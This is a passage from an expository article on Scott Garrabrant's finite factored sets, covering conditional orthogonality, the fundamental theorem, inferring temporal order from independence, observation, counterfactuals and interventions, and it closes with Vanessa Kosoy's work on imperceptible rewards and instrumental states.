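Garrabrant has a similar remedy for the Go player whose forecast, move and result seem to form a loop. If the player correctly foresees who will win a corner of the board, the forecast is a coarser version of the final position and so comes before it. The forecast can then come before the move, and the move before the full result, without any loop. This works only if the forecast is a function of what actually happens, and real forecasts are sometimes wrong. When Filan raised this objection, Garrabrant replied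 that even if nothing in the world is strictly deterministic, our simplified models of it often are. This reply seems reasonable for a calculator, but less so for a Go player.

The theory also does not yet cover continuous time. In an infinite string of bits with one factor for each position, the bits from any given position onwards determine whether the string contains finitely many 1s. No position belongs to every such set of bits, so there is no smallest set that determines the answer, and the question's history is undefined. Garrabrant hopes that an extension to infinite sets could be useful in physics.

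### Grue and bleen

The order of partitions also orders concepts, some of which are primitive and others built from them. Garrabrant connects this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines something as grue if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We take this as evidence that all emeralds are green, but not that all are grue. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is to explain and justify the difference.

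Calling "grue" the more complicated word doesn't solve the problem, because which word is more complicated depends on the words you start with. Something is bleen, the reverse of grue, if it is blue and observed, or green and unobserved. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved", and would find our word just as contrived.

Garrabrant's version uses a number in place of whether something has been observed. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either green or blue. It is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. This has the same structure as the two-bit example, with number as X, colour as V, and grueness (whether the symbol is grue or bleen) as Y. If number and colour are the factors, colour is strictly before grueness. In this sense colour is the more primitive concept and grueness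 is derived from it.

Someone who took number and grueness as the factors would reach the opposite conclusion, so the definition alone does not solve the puzzle. But it turns a dispute about words into a question about which properties arise independently, and statistics can sometimes answer it. If most symbols are green, number is independent of colour but not of grueness, just as the first of two biased coins is independent of the second but not of whether they match. This favours colour as the factor. If green and blue are equally common, number is independent of grueness too, so the statistics give no reason to prefer colour or grueness.

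Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt extends this result to a broad class of linear models, and asks how far the possibility of intervening in a system, or a preference for simpler descriptions, can help us choose between them.

Goodman's own case is harder than Garrabrant's version, where we can examine symbols of both numbers and compare their colours. In Goodman's case, all our evidence comes from observed emeralds, so we cannot test whether an emerald's colour is independent of its being observed.

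## Inferring time from probabilities

Probabilities can provide evidence for or against a factorisation if we assume that its factors are independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it lies in. For example, if the factors are two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, the outcome HH has probability 0.63. Different factorisations of the same set make different variables independent, so the independences in the data are evidence about the factors, and therefore about which variables come before which.

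### History after learning something

Some of this evidence is conditional independence, so the theory also needs to define history given what is already known. The original definition does not carry over directly. Suppose the factors are two coins and we learn that they match, so only HH and TT remain. Either coin alone now determines the first coin's result. These two sets of factors don't overlap, so there is no unique smallest set that determines the result.

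Garrabrant solves this problem by adding a condition. Let E be the set of possibilities that remain. The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors C such that:

- the factors in C determine which part of X an element of E lies in;
- whenever s and t are in E, the element that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the others is also in E.

In the matching coins example, combining the first coin from HH with the second from TT gives HT, which is not in E. Neither coin alone meets the second condition, so the history of each coin, given that they match, contains both coins.

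The second condition ensures that learning E has not linked the factors inside the history to those outside it. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, AI researcher Rohin Shah explains that we can imagine a different value for any factor outside the history without contradicting the evidence. In one of Shah's examples, the factors are three bits. If we learn that all three are equal, the history of the first bit grows to include all three. If we learn only that the first two are equal, we can still change the third freely, so the history contains just the first two.

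X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every part z of Z, the history of X given z and the history of Y given z share no factor. Two coins are orthogonal at first, but not once we condition on whether they match. The sprinkler, the rain and the wet pavement follow the same pattern.

### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's main result connects this definition to probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when, in every distribution that makes the factors independent, all parts x, y and z satisfy

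P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

When P(z) is above zero, this is the usual definition of conditional independence, rearranged to avoid dividing by P(z).

One direction of the theorem is unsurprising, because variables that draw on separate independent sources are independent. The harder direction is that whenever two histories overlap, even in a single factor, some choice of probabilities for the factors makes the variables dependent.

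The proof translates sets into polynomials. We give each part of each factor its own letter, such as h₁ and t₁ for heads and tails on the first coin and h₂ and t₂ for the second. An element becomes the product of its letters, and a set becomes the sum of its elements' products. Garrabrant calls this sum the set's characteristic polynomial. Replacing each letter with its probability gives the probability of the set.

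The polynomial of all four outcomes, h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂, splits into (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂), with one bracket for each coin. The polynomial for "the coins match", h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, does not split. In general, the way a polynomial splits shows which factors the evidence has linked.

Write Q(E) for the polynomial of a set E. If the histories of X and Y given z share no factor, then the polynomials of z, of "x and z", of "y and z" and of "x, y and z" all split in the same place. One piece covers the history of X and the other covers the remaining factors. Multiplying the pieces together gives

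Q(z) × Q(x and y and z) = Q(x and z) × Q(y and z).

This holds whatever numbers we put in for the letters, so X and Y are independent given Z in every allowed distribution.

For the other direction, suppose X and Y are independent given Z in every allowed distribution. Then the difference between the two sides of the equation is a polynomial that is zero for all positive values of the letters. Only the zero polynomial has this property, so the two sides are the same polynomial, and Q(z) divides Q(x and z) × Q(y and z).

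Any piece of Q(z) that does not split further behaves like a prime number, which divides a product only if it divides one of the numbers multiplied. The piece must therefore divide Q(x and z) for every x, or Q(y and z) for every y. In the first case, the factors in that piece make no difference to X once we know z, so they are outside the history of X. In the second case, they are outside the history of Y for the same reason. No factor is therefore in both histories.

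With the matching coins, let x be heads on the first coin and y be heads on the second. The left side is (h₁h₂ + t₁t₂)h₁h₂ and the right side is (h₁h₂)². These are different polynomials, so the coins are not orthogonal given that they match.

The theorem concerns only independences that hold in every allowed distribution. For example, when two fair coins are flipped, the first coin is independent of whether the coins match, even though the histories of these two variables overlap. This independence does not count because it disappears if the second coin is even slightly biased. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example in their 2024 paper but bias the first coin instead. That would preserve this independence and break the one between the second coin and whether the coins match.

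They also prove that variables are orthogonal if they stay independent under every sufficiently small change in the probabilities of the factors, so it is enough to check a small region. Variables that are not orthogonal can therefore be independent only if the probabilities are finely tuned. This makes it reasonable to treat independence in the data as a sign of orthogonality. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

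### The order of two bits

Suppose a machine prints two bits at a time, with these long-run frequencies:

| | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| First bit 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

As before, X is the first bit, Y is the second, and V is whether they are equal. The bits are equal 90% of the time. X and V are independent, since 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and the other three cells work out the same way. Y and V are dependent, since 0.66 × 0.90 is 0.594, not 0.63. X and Y are also dependent.

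To find out what follows from this, Garrabrant considers every possible model of the four strings. A model is a finite factored set with a function that assigns one of the strings to each element. Several elements may produce the same string, so a model can contain hidden structure. A model fits if it makes the independent variables orthogonal and the dependent ones not orthogonal. In any model that fits, X is strictly before Y:

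1. The second bit and V together determine the first bit, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
3. The same argument with X and V exchanged shows that all of h(V) is in h(Y).
4. The bits are sometimes equal and sometimes not, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so h(Y) is strictly larger than h(X).

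In the simplest process that fits, the machine picks the first bit, with a 70% chance of a 0, and then copies it correctly 90% of the time. But the conclusion holds for any number of hidden factors.

Pearl's method cannot order the two bits if they are the only variables it is given. A graph with an arrow from X to Y can produce any distribution over two bits, and so can one with the arrow reversed. For instance, the machine would produce the same frequencies if it picked the second bit first, with a 66% chance of a 0, and then made the first bit 0 with a probability of about 95% if the second is 0 and about 21% if it is 1.

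However, Pearl's method gives Garrabrant's answer if someone adds V to the list. X and V are independent, each is related to Y, and they become dependent once we know Y, so the arrows run from X and V into Y. In this example, Garrabrant's advance is that nobody has to think of V, because the theory covers all 15 partitions of the four strings. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with an earlier method for finding independence between functions of variables, but it works only for two binary variables.

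The two-bit argument works only when copying errors are exactly as common for 0s as for 1s. Suppose the machine copies a 0 correctly 90% of the time but a 1 only 80% of the time. The frequencies become 0.63, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.24, and no two of X, Y and V are independent. X comes first in some models that fit these frequencies and Y comes first in others, so the order can't be inferred. Frequencies in real samples also fluctuate, so someone has to decide how close to independence is close enough.

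It also assumes that we see all of the machine's output. Discarding some of the strings according to a rule can create or destroy independences. Garrabrant suggests a weaker kind of inference for such cases, using models in which some elements produce no visible outcome.

"Before" still refers to dependence here, not to dates. The machine could print the second bit, an unreliable copy of a hidden bit, and only later print the first bit, an exact copy. The frequencies would be the same, so the first bit would still be strictly before the second.

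### A third bit

Garrabrant's next example adds a third bit, Z, and requires conditional orthogonality. As before, X is orthogonal to V. X and V are each orthogonal to Z given Y, but not otherwise, and Y does not fully determine Z. In every model with these properties, X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

X and V depend on separate factors, but learning Y links all of those factors, just as learning that two coins match links the coins. Since Z is orthogonal to X given Y, none of these factors can affect Z once Y is known. Yet Z is not orthogonal to X overall, so at least some of them must affect Z, and they can do so only by changing Y. Any factor that can change Y can then also change Z, so the history of Z contains the whole history of Y. It also contains at least one other factor, because Y does not determine Z.

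Garrabrant's model for this example shows why hidden structure is useful. Its first two factors are X and V. The third has three parts: the last bit is 0, the last bit is 1, or the last bit copies the second. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements for eight strings. If the three parts have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, the last bit differs from the second with probability 30% when the second bit is 0, and 10% when it is 1. Y is still before Z, even though copying errors are three times as common for 0s as for 1s. Only the first step, from X to Y, requires the two kinds of error to be equally common.

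### Accidental independence

The method fails if the first bit is fair. Suppose the machine still copies it correctly nine times in ten, so the frequencies of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. X is independent of V, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, but now Y is independent of V as well. If X and V are orthogonal, h(V) lies inside h(Y) by the earlier argument. If Y and V are also orthogonal, h(V) and h(Y) share no factor. Then h(V) would have to be empty, which is impossible because the bits are sometimes equal and sometimes not, so no model fits.

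At least one of the two independences must therefore be accidental. We know which one because we know how the machine works, but we could not tell from the frequencies alone. A machine that picked a fair second bit and made the first an unreliable copy would produce the same frequencies. We could ignore one of the independences and find a model that fits the other, but the order we inferred would depend on which one we ignored.

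Shah considers the failure with fair coins "accidental", because a probability of exactly 0.5 is very special. This defence works well for a bent coin or a noisy measurement, but it is weaker where symmetry or design makes probabilities exactly equal. For example, a message can be encrypted by combining it with a random string of bits using exclusive-or, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the random string is uniform, the result is independent of the message, and the encryption relies on this independence to keep the message secret. Garrabrant and colleagues use an encrypted message of this kind to show how statistical independence differs from orthogonality. The result is computed from the message, so their histories overlap even though the two are statistically independent.

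The uniform distribution on four elements is the extreme case. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4, any two of X, Y and V are independent, but any two together determine the third. So X is independent of Y and of V, but not of the two combined. Orthogonality cannot behave this way, because the history of a combination is the union of the separate histories. If h(X) shares no factor with h(Y) or h(V), it shares none with their union, so X is orthogonal to the combination. Garrabrant and colleagues call this rule composition, and statistical independence does not always satisfy it.

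This is an obstacle to one of the uses Garrabrant had in mind, inferring which mathematical facts depend on which from the probabilities that logical induction gives to mathematical statements. A reasoner that cannot yet compute two distant digits of π should give each a probability of about 1/2 of being even, and each of the four combinations about 1/4. The parities of the two digits, together with whether those parities match, then form the exclusive-or pattern. Garrabrant expects approximately uniform distributions like this to come up many times in logical induction and does not know how to do the inference when they do. Pearl's method seems no better here, because mathematical statements so often determine one another.

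### Factored space models

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues restates the theory in the language of random variables. A factored space is a product of finite sets, one for each factor, and every variable is a function on it. A factored space model adds a variable for what we observe, and it models a distribution if some choice of independent distributions for the factors produces that distribution. This is a weak requirement, because a model with a single factor can produce any distribution. A model meets a stronger requirement, being a perfect map of the distribution, if its orthogonalities are exactly the independences in the distribution. Similarly, a graph is a perfect map if its d-separations are exactly those independences.

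A factored space model can be a perfect map for the energies of a gas's particles, its temperature and a noisy thermometer reading, but no graph can. In a simple example with two particles, each has energy 0 or 1, and the reading is their mean energy plus random noise. The factors are the two energies and the noise.

- If we know that the mean is 1/2, one particle has energy 1 and the other 0. The history of the energies contains both energy factors, while the history of the reading contains only the noise. If the mean is 0 or 1, the energies are certain and their history is empty. So the energies and the reading are orthogonal given the mean.
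- If we know the energies, the mean is certain and its history is empty. So the mean and the reading are orthogonal given the energies.
- If we know nothing, the history of the reading contains all three factors and overlaps with the others. So the reading is not orthogonal to the energies or to the mean.

Graphs fail here because d-separation always obeys a rule called intersection: if A is separated from B given C, and from C given B, then A is separated from B and C together. Statistical independence obeys this rule when every combination of values has a probability above zero. But when one variable is a function of another, some combinations are impossible, such as two energies of 0 with a mean of 1. Orthogonality does not obey the rule, so it can represent these cases. An older extension, D-separation (with a capital D), allows for variables that are functions of their direct causes,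 but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it does not cover this example either.

Ordinary d-separation is a special case of the new theory. The construction that turns an arrow from A to B into three factors works for any graph. It gives each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that variables in the graph are d-separated exactly when they are orthogonal in the resulting space. The fundamental theorem then implies the known result that d-separation identifies the independences that hold in every distribution fitting a graph.

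Any distribution that has a graph as a perfect map therefore also has a factored space model as one. The thermometer example has only a factored space model as a perfect map. Translating a graph into a factored space model can require many factors. For example, a variable with ten binary causes needs 1,024. The exclusive-or of fair coins has no perfect map of either kind, because d-separation and orthogonality both obey composition and this distribution violates it.

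### Infinitely many factors

A question's history can be undefined when there are infinitely many factors. One example is the question of whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many 1s. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) extends the theory to any number of factors by choosing a reference distribution and ignoring events with probability zero under it. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, the string contains infinitely many 1s with probability 1, so the answer is certain and the question's history is empty.

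Garrabrant had not expected the fundamental theorem to hold for arbitrary infinite sets, and gave a likely counterexample. "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" both depend on every bit, so they should not be orthogonal. But in any distribution that makes the bits independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two questions are always independent. Mayer avoids the conflict by accepting that the questions are orthogonal, because at least one of them has a certain answer under the reference distribution and therefore an empty history. The theorem then holds in its original form for all distributions that keep the factors independent and assign probability zero to the same events as the reference distribution.

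Mayer also shows that some reference distribution is necessary. The example has two continuous sources and a variable, each value of which leaves four possibilities, arranged like the corners of a rectangle. By the finite definition, learning this variable does not link the sources, because combining the first source's value from one corner with the second's from another always gives one of the four corners. If the four corners are equally likely, the sources are independent given the variable. But if each source is uniform over its whole range, one corner is slightly less likely than the others, with a relative weight of 15/16 in one version, and the sources are dependent given the variable. No single history is therefore right for both distributions.

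Mayer's other main result is that history is the largest function that satisfies four conditions:

- the history of X given Z depends only on the value of Z;
- two histories are disjoint exactly when the variables are independent in every allowed distribution;
- a variable that carries more information never has a smaller history;
- any factor about which there is still something to learn belongs to its own history.

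The last condition prevents us from swapping the factors' labels. Mayer wants the largest such function because larger histories are less likely to be disjoint, which makes orthogonality harder to satisfy. These conditions determine a unique answer, much as Shannon's requirements determine the formula for entropy. But the second condition is the fundamental theorem itself, so the result supports using history to keep track of independence more than it supports the claim that smaller histories come earlier in time.

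### Computing the order

The arguments for two and three bits took some ingenuity, and it would be better if a program could find them. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any program could always decide if a given order follows from a list of orthogonalities. A program could check larger and larger models for one that fits the list but lacks the order. Finding one would show that the order does not follow, but if the program found none, a larger model might still be a counterexample. A limit on the size of the models to check would solve this, but Garrabrant had not found one. A program could also search for proofs like the one for two bits, though it was unclear whether this could be fast.

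The lists grow quickly with the number of outcomes. A set of four outcomes has 15 partitions, which gives 3,375 statements of the form "X is orthogonal to Y given Z". A set of eight outcomes, enough for only three bits, has 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion such statements.

Garrabrant also suggests inferring time from the probabilities without listing independences. A model with ten binary factors has only ten probabilities to adjust. If it produces 100 distinguishable outcomes, an arbitrary distribution over them takes 99 numbers to specify, so the model can match only a small fraction of the possible distributions. Observing a distribution that the model can match would be evidence for it, even if no two variables were independent.

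Garrabrant's larger hope was to infer time from raw data that nobody has already sorted into variables. In 2025, Mayer applied the theory to a more modest problem, finding the direction of causation in a toy example. Mayer is confident that further work will lead to better statistical methods for discovering causes.

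## Observation and counterfactuals in a factored set

Garrabrant developed factored sets mainly to model agents, and partly to infer time from statistics. On AXRP, Garrabrant expected future work to use little probability, and hoped to use factored sets where researchers now draw graphs of an agent and its surroundings. The last part of Garrabrant's 2021 paper sketches how factored sets could model observations, counterfactuals and the loops between forecasts and choices. Garrabrant calls this part speculative and thinks some of its ideas will very likely fail.

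### What it takes to observe something

Someone who sees rain outside plans for rain and ignores what the plan would do on a dry day. Garrabrant's definition of observation captures when this shortcut is safe. Let A be the partition of the possibilities by what the agent chooses, let E be an event such as rain, and let W be the partition by everything the agent cares about. Then A observes E with respect to W if:

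- A is orthogonal to whether E holds;
- A is orthogonal to W given that E does not hold.

So the choice doesn't affect whether it rains, and if it doesn't rain, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. The definition only specifies when the agent can safely assume that E is true, even though E may be false.

In one game, a player who cares only about winning sees how a coin has landed, names a side, and wins a dollar for naming the right one. The three factors are the coin, the answer the player would give on seeing heads, and the answer they would give on seeing tails. Each factor has two parts, so there are eight possibilities.

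The answer for heads observes heads because it shares no factor with the coin and, if the coin lands tails, winning depends only on the answer for tails. The player can therefore choose the answer for heads as if the coin were certain to land heads. Similarly, the answer for tails observes tails.

The whole policy, which combines the two answers, does not observe heads, because the answer for tails still matters if the coin lands tails. Garrabrant therefore gives a separate definition of observing a partition. The policy observes the coin if it is orthogonal to the coin and we can split it into one piece for each side, here the two answers, such that each piece is orthogonal to W when the coin shows the other side.

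If the player has to name a side without seeing the coin, they give a single answer that matters whether the coin lands heads or tails. We can't split that answer into the pieces the definition requires, so the player doesn't observe the coin. We can therefore use the definition to distinguish looking from guessing without mentioning eyes, signals or when the player learns the result.

### Two puzzles about prediction

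In Newcomb's problem, the person can't see whether the predictor has put money in the large box. Gary Drescher's 2006 version makes both boxes transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects that the person, on seeing it full, would take it and leave the small one, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the person sees that the large box is full. Taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, but someone who would take both would never have seen it full.

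The history of "Is the large box full?" includes what the person would do on seeing a full box. The choice is therefore not orthogonal to whether the box is full, so the person does not observe, in Garrabrant's sense, that the box is full, even though the money is in plain view. People who assume that the box is full will plan to take both boxes, so they will find the large one empty and get $1,000, whereas people who compare whole policies will plan to leave the small box and get $1,000,000.

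In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009), a predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the person $10,000, but only if it expects the person would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. But before the flip, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

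The choice does not affect the coin here. But if the coin lands heads, the choice affects how much money the person gets, so the person does not observe tails and can't safely ignore the possibility of heads.

This doesn't settle whether to pay. Someone who has seen the coin land tails might care only about the possibilities where it does. For this person, W puts all the heads possibilities into a single part. The choice makes no difference to W if the coin lands heads, so the person does observe tails and should keep the $100. Under this definition, people who disagree about whether to pay are disagreeing about what to care about, and both sides can accept the definition.

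In the ordinary sense, someone looking at a full glass box observes that it is full. Garrabrant's concept of observation is closer to what an agent may treat as settled when it chooses. It is all-or-nothing, so a predictor that does barely better than chance rules out observation just as a perfect one does. Garrabrant suggests that agents could assume orthogonality as an approximation. For example, an agent that sees heads might assume that its decision has no effect on worlds where the coin landed tails. The paper does not explain how to tell when the approximation is good enough.

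### When a counterfactual has an answer

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A factorisation suggests a simple way to evaluate one, which is to change some factors and leave the rest alone. Garrabrant calls the function that does this a chimera function, because it combines properties of different elements into a single element.

In the two-bit example, let the factors be the first bit and whether the bits are equal, and start from 00. If we change the first bit and keep the bits equal, we get 11. But "what if the second bit had been 1?" has two answers. We could make the bits unequal and get 01, or change the first bit and get 11. The second bit depends on both factors, so setting it to 1 does not determine which factor to change.

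Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. Only four of the 15 partitions of the four strings meet this requirement: the first bit, whether the bits are equal, the two combined, and the trivial partition with one part.

A weaker version requires an answer only about the things we care about. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in the history of X are together orthogonal to W. In the earlier example of two gas particles and a noisy thermometer that shows their mean energy, suppose both energies are 0. If the mean had been 1/2, either particle could have been the one with energy 1. But if the noise stays the same, the thermometer shows the same reading either way, so the mean is counterfactable relative to the reading. It is not counterfactable relative to a detector that measures only the first particle.

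Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others do not. A commenter on one of his later posts asked about real events, such as a snowstorm in Vermont last night. The previous day's weather did not lead to a storm, so to imagine one we have to change that weather too, and then whatever led to it. The history of any real event includes almost everything that happened on Earth before it. A counterfactable event would then have to specify more or less the whole state of the world at some time.

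Garrabrant replied that we can take much of the past as given, which makes the histories smaller, and that we can reason with a simplified model of the world. Counterfactability can also be a matter of degree, because we can add details to an event until it is approximately counterfactable. These are sensible approaches, but someone has to choose the model and what to hold fixed, and different choices can give different answers.

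### Loops between forecasts and choices

In the essay *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant describes an agent as a mechanism through which the future affects the past, because it chooses actions for their consequences. Commenters objected that agents act on models of the future, which can be wrong. One pointed out that if agents could act on the actual future, nobody would die in an accident or lose money on the stock market.

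The objection holds for ordinary forecasts, which depend only on the past, but loops are harder to avoid when a forecast cannot be wrong. One of Garrabrant's examples is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, both find a proof and cooperate. Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's.

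As with the Go player, Garrabrant's proposed solution is that an abstract version of something can come before the detailed version. The proof that the programs will cooperate comes before the full details of how they run. Similarly, Garrabrant treats an agent's model of its decision's effects as a coarser version of those effects. Suppose the model depends on factor a, the decision on a and b, and the effects on a, b and c. Then the model comes before the decision, which comes before the effects. If the effects are detailed enough to reveal a, the model is also a coarser version of them.

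Causal graphs work badly when one variable is a coarser description of another. The coarse variable is a deterministic function of the detailed one, so the arrow runs from detailed to coarse and the coarse variable comes later. For example, a gas's temperature comes after the energies of its particles. We could put the coarse variable first instead, but then we could also add a copy of it after the detailed one, and it is unclear what would stop us from swapping the copies. In a factored set, the copies are the same variable, so this problem does not arise.

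This order removes the loop, but an agent choosing between actions also has to compare what each would lead to. A coarser version of the actual effects covers only the action it takes. The program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill made its mistake about the action it did not take, and a better order of events would not have prevented that.

Garrabrant also defines time conditional on an event, by comparing histories given that event. For example, two envelopes each contain a message, and a coin flip decides whether a report covers both messages or only the first. The history of the report contains both messages and the coin flip, so the messages together are strictly before the report. But given that the report covers only the first message, its history contains only that message, so the report is strictly before the two messages together. On AXRP, Garrabrant suggested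 that agents may be distinctive because different orders of time conflict for them, but called this a vague hope.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's earlier theory of agents (2020) starts from Cartesian frames rather than factors. A Cartesian frame is like a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell is the resulting world. For example, the rows might be taking an umbrella or leaving it, and the columns rain or sun. Garrabrant said on AXRP that the theory was unsatisfying because it took for granted that one can vary the row and the column independently, and Garrabrant wanted to derive that too. This led to the idea of orthogonality.

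A factored set with two factors, together with a function from its elements to worlds, is in effect a Cartesian frame, but it does not record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant says that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time. Two factors certainly allow little temporal order, because any two variables that depend on both the agent and the environment have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. A game with several moves needs more factors.

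The theory of Cartesian frames also includes a definition of when one agent is part of another, and Garrabrant carried this idea over to factored sets. Suppose a team affects the world only through its official output. Once we know the output, we learn nothing more about the world from one member's choices. Garrabrant therefore calls C a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to the world given D.

Filan found it strange that this definition still holds if we swap the subagent and the world, and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would help. Garrabrant saw no good reason to add a restriction, because the aim was to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. But Garrabrant also admitted being more confused about how to define agents after developing factored sets than before.

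### Interventions

Pearl's theory distinguishes seeing something from making it happen. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If we see that the pavement is wet, the probability of rain rises to about 69%. If we wet the pavement with a hose, the probability of rain stays at 20%. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities, as a model that gives both the distribution we observe and a procedure for deriving the distributions that result from interventions. Pearl writes an intervention with the symbol "do".

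In a factored set, we can always change one factor and leave the others alone. Garrabrant said on AXRP that one could see a factored set as "a theory of intervention" for this reason. It is harder to intervene on variables that are not factors, such as whether the pavement is wet. When a reader asked what corresponds to "do" in a factored set, another answered that nothing does, which is therefore only partly right.

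We can represent the hose if we start from a causal graph. The translation by Garrabrant and colleagues gives three factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet without rain, and whether it would be wet with rain. Using the hose sets both pavement factors to "wet". They are independent of the rain, so the probability of rain given that both are "wet" is still 20%. Intervening therefore has the same effect as conditioning on a more specific event than "the pavement is wet". In *Intervening is Conditioning*, the philosopher Franz Huber defends a similar thesis about causal models in general, that probabilities after an intervention are specific conditional probabilities.

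But we need the graph to know which factors to change. We could also get wet pavement by making it rain and setting only the factor for rainy days to "wet", and the factored set alone does not determine which of these changes counts as intervening on the pavement. Pearl's graphs also show which causes are direct, while Garrabrant's order shows only what comes before what.

The reader who said that nothing corresponds to "do" argued that an intervention can lead to a causally impossible world, while a factored set contains only possible ones. For example, if a photocopy matches the original letter in every possibility, Garrabrant treats the two as one variable. No element of the set has an altered photocopy and an unaltered letter, so we can't ask what would happen if someone changed only the photocopy unless we first add such possibilities to the set. In Pearl's theory, the letter and the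 photocopy can be separate variables from the start.

Knowing the order of causes is also not enough to answer every counterfactual. Suppose 80% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it. If recovery with treatment and recovery without it are separate, independent factors, then 10% of patients would recover only if untreated. But the rates would be the same if a single factor determined that 50% recover either way, 30% only if treated and 20% not at all, in which case the treatment would harm nobody. Treatment comes before recovery in both models, and even a randomised trial could not distinguish them. Pearl's theory has the same difficulty, because different structural equations can give the same results in every experiment.

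Another commenter doubted that Garrabrant's order is about causes at all, and described three cases involving ten envelopes with numbers inside. In the first, Alice looks in three envelopes and Bob looks in all ten. In the second, Alice looks in three and tells Bob what she saw, and Bob looks in the other seven. In the third, Bob looks in all ten and tells Alice what is in three. In every case, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, because it depends on fewer envelopes. In the same discussion, Garrabrant tentatively endorsed a view like this and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement with Pearl.

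Interventions do distinguish the three cases. Tricking Alice about a number makes Bob wrong too only in the case where she tells him what she saw. The order can also distinguish the cases if the set of possibilities includes mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob can each misread a number or mishear what the other says, and each kind of mistake is a separate factor. Alice's beliefs then come before Bob's only when she tells him. When Bob tells her, his beliefs about the three envelopes come before hers.

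## Rewards defined by the experiments that could measure them

Garrabrant's definition of observation depends on a partition by everything the agent cares about, but he places no limits on what that can be. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from experience which actions bring the most reward, the agent usually perceives its reward at every step, so it can care only about what reaches its senses. People can also care about things they never perceive. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She cares about the result, though she will probably never see it. Kosoy asked what kind of reward function such an agent could have, and when the agent could learn to do well by that standard.

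### A problem no agent can learn

Attaching a reward to each state of the world, the obvious approach, can make learning impossible when the agent can't tell which state it is in. Kosoy shows this with a small example. The world has three states, with rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1. The agent starts in the state with reward 1/2 and presses one of two buttons at every step. Under one hypothesis, the first button always leads to the state with reward 1 and the second to the state with reward 0. Under the other, the buttons' effects are swapped. The agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, and it sees the same thing whatever happens.

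Suppose that a reward n steps in the future counts for 0.9ⁿ times as much as a reward now. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at each step is 1/2, for a total of 1/2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The first agent's regret, the expected reward it loses by not knowing the true environment from the start, is therefore 4.5. More experience cannot reduce this regret, because the observations carry no information about the buttons. Every mistake in this world can be undone, since a single press can always return the agent to the good state, but the agent never learns which button to press.

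One could instead reward the agent with the expected value of the true reward given everything it has observed, which it can always compute. If U(x) is the value of world x and d is what the agent has observed, the new reward is U′(d) = E[U(x) | d]. Every policy has the same expected total under U′ as under U, so the agent has no reason to behave differently, but its regret changes. In the example, U′ is always 1/2, so even the informed agent gets 5, and an agent that presses buttons blindly has zero regret, as if it had nothing left to learn.

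*The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, calls this substitution the obvious workaround and rejects it. The substitution also ties the reward to one agent's senses, which makes it hard to define when two agents with different senses want the same thing.

### States defined by their responses

The good and bad states in the example have different rewards, but no agent could detect any difference between them. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affects nothing in the world. Her solution is to identify a state with how it would respond to every course of action. She calls a state defined this way an instrumental state, though "instrumental" here does not mean "valued as a means".

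Instrumental states are defined recursively. There is only one zero-step instrumental state, because there is nothing to respond to. An instrumental state for n + 1 steps specifies the probability of each observation after each action and, for each observation that can occur, the n-step instrumental state that follows. A full instrumental state does this for an endless future, so it completely describes how an environment would respond to the agent from now on. If two states give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state.

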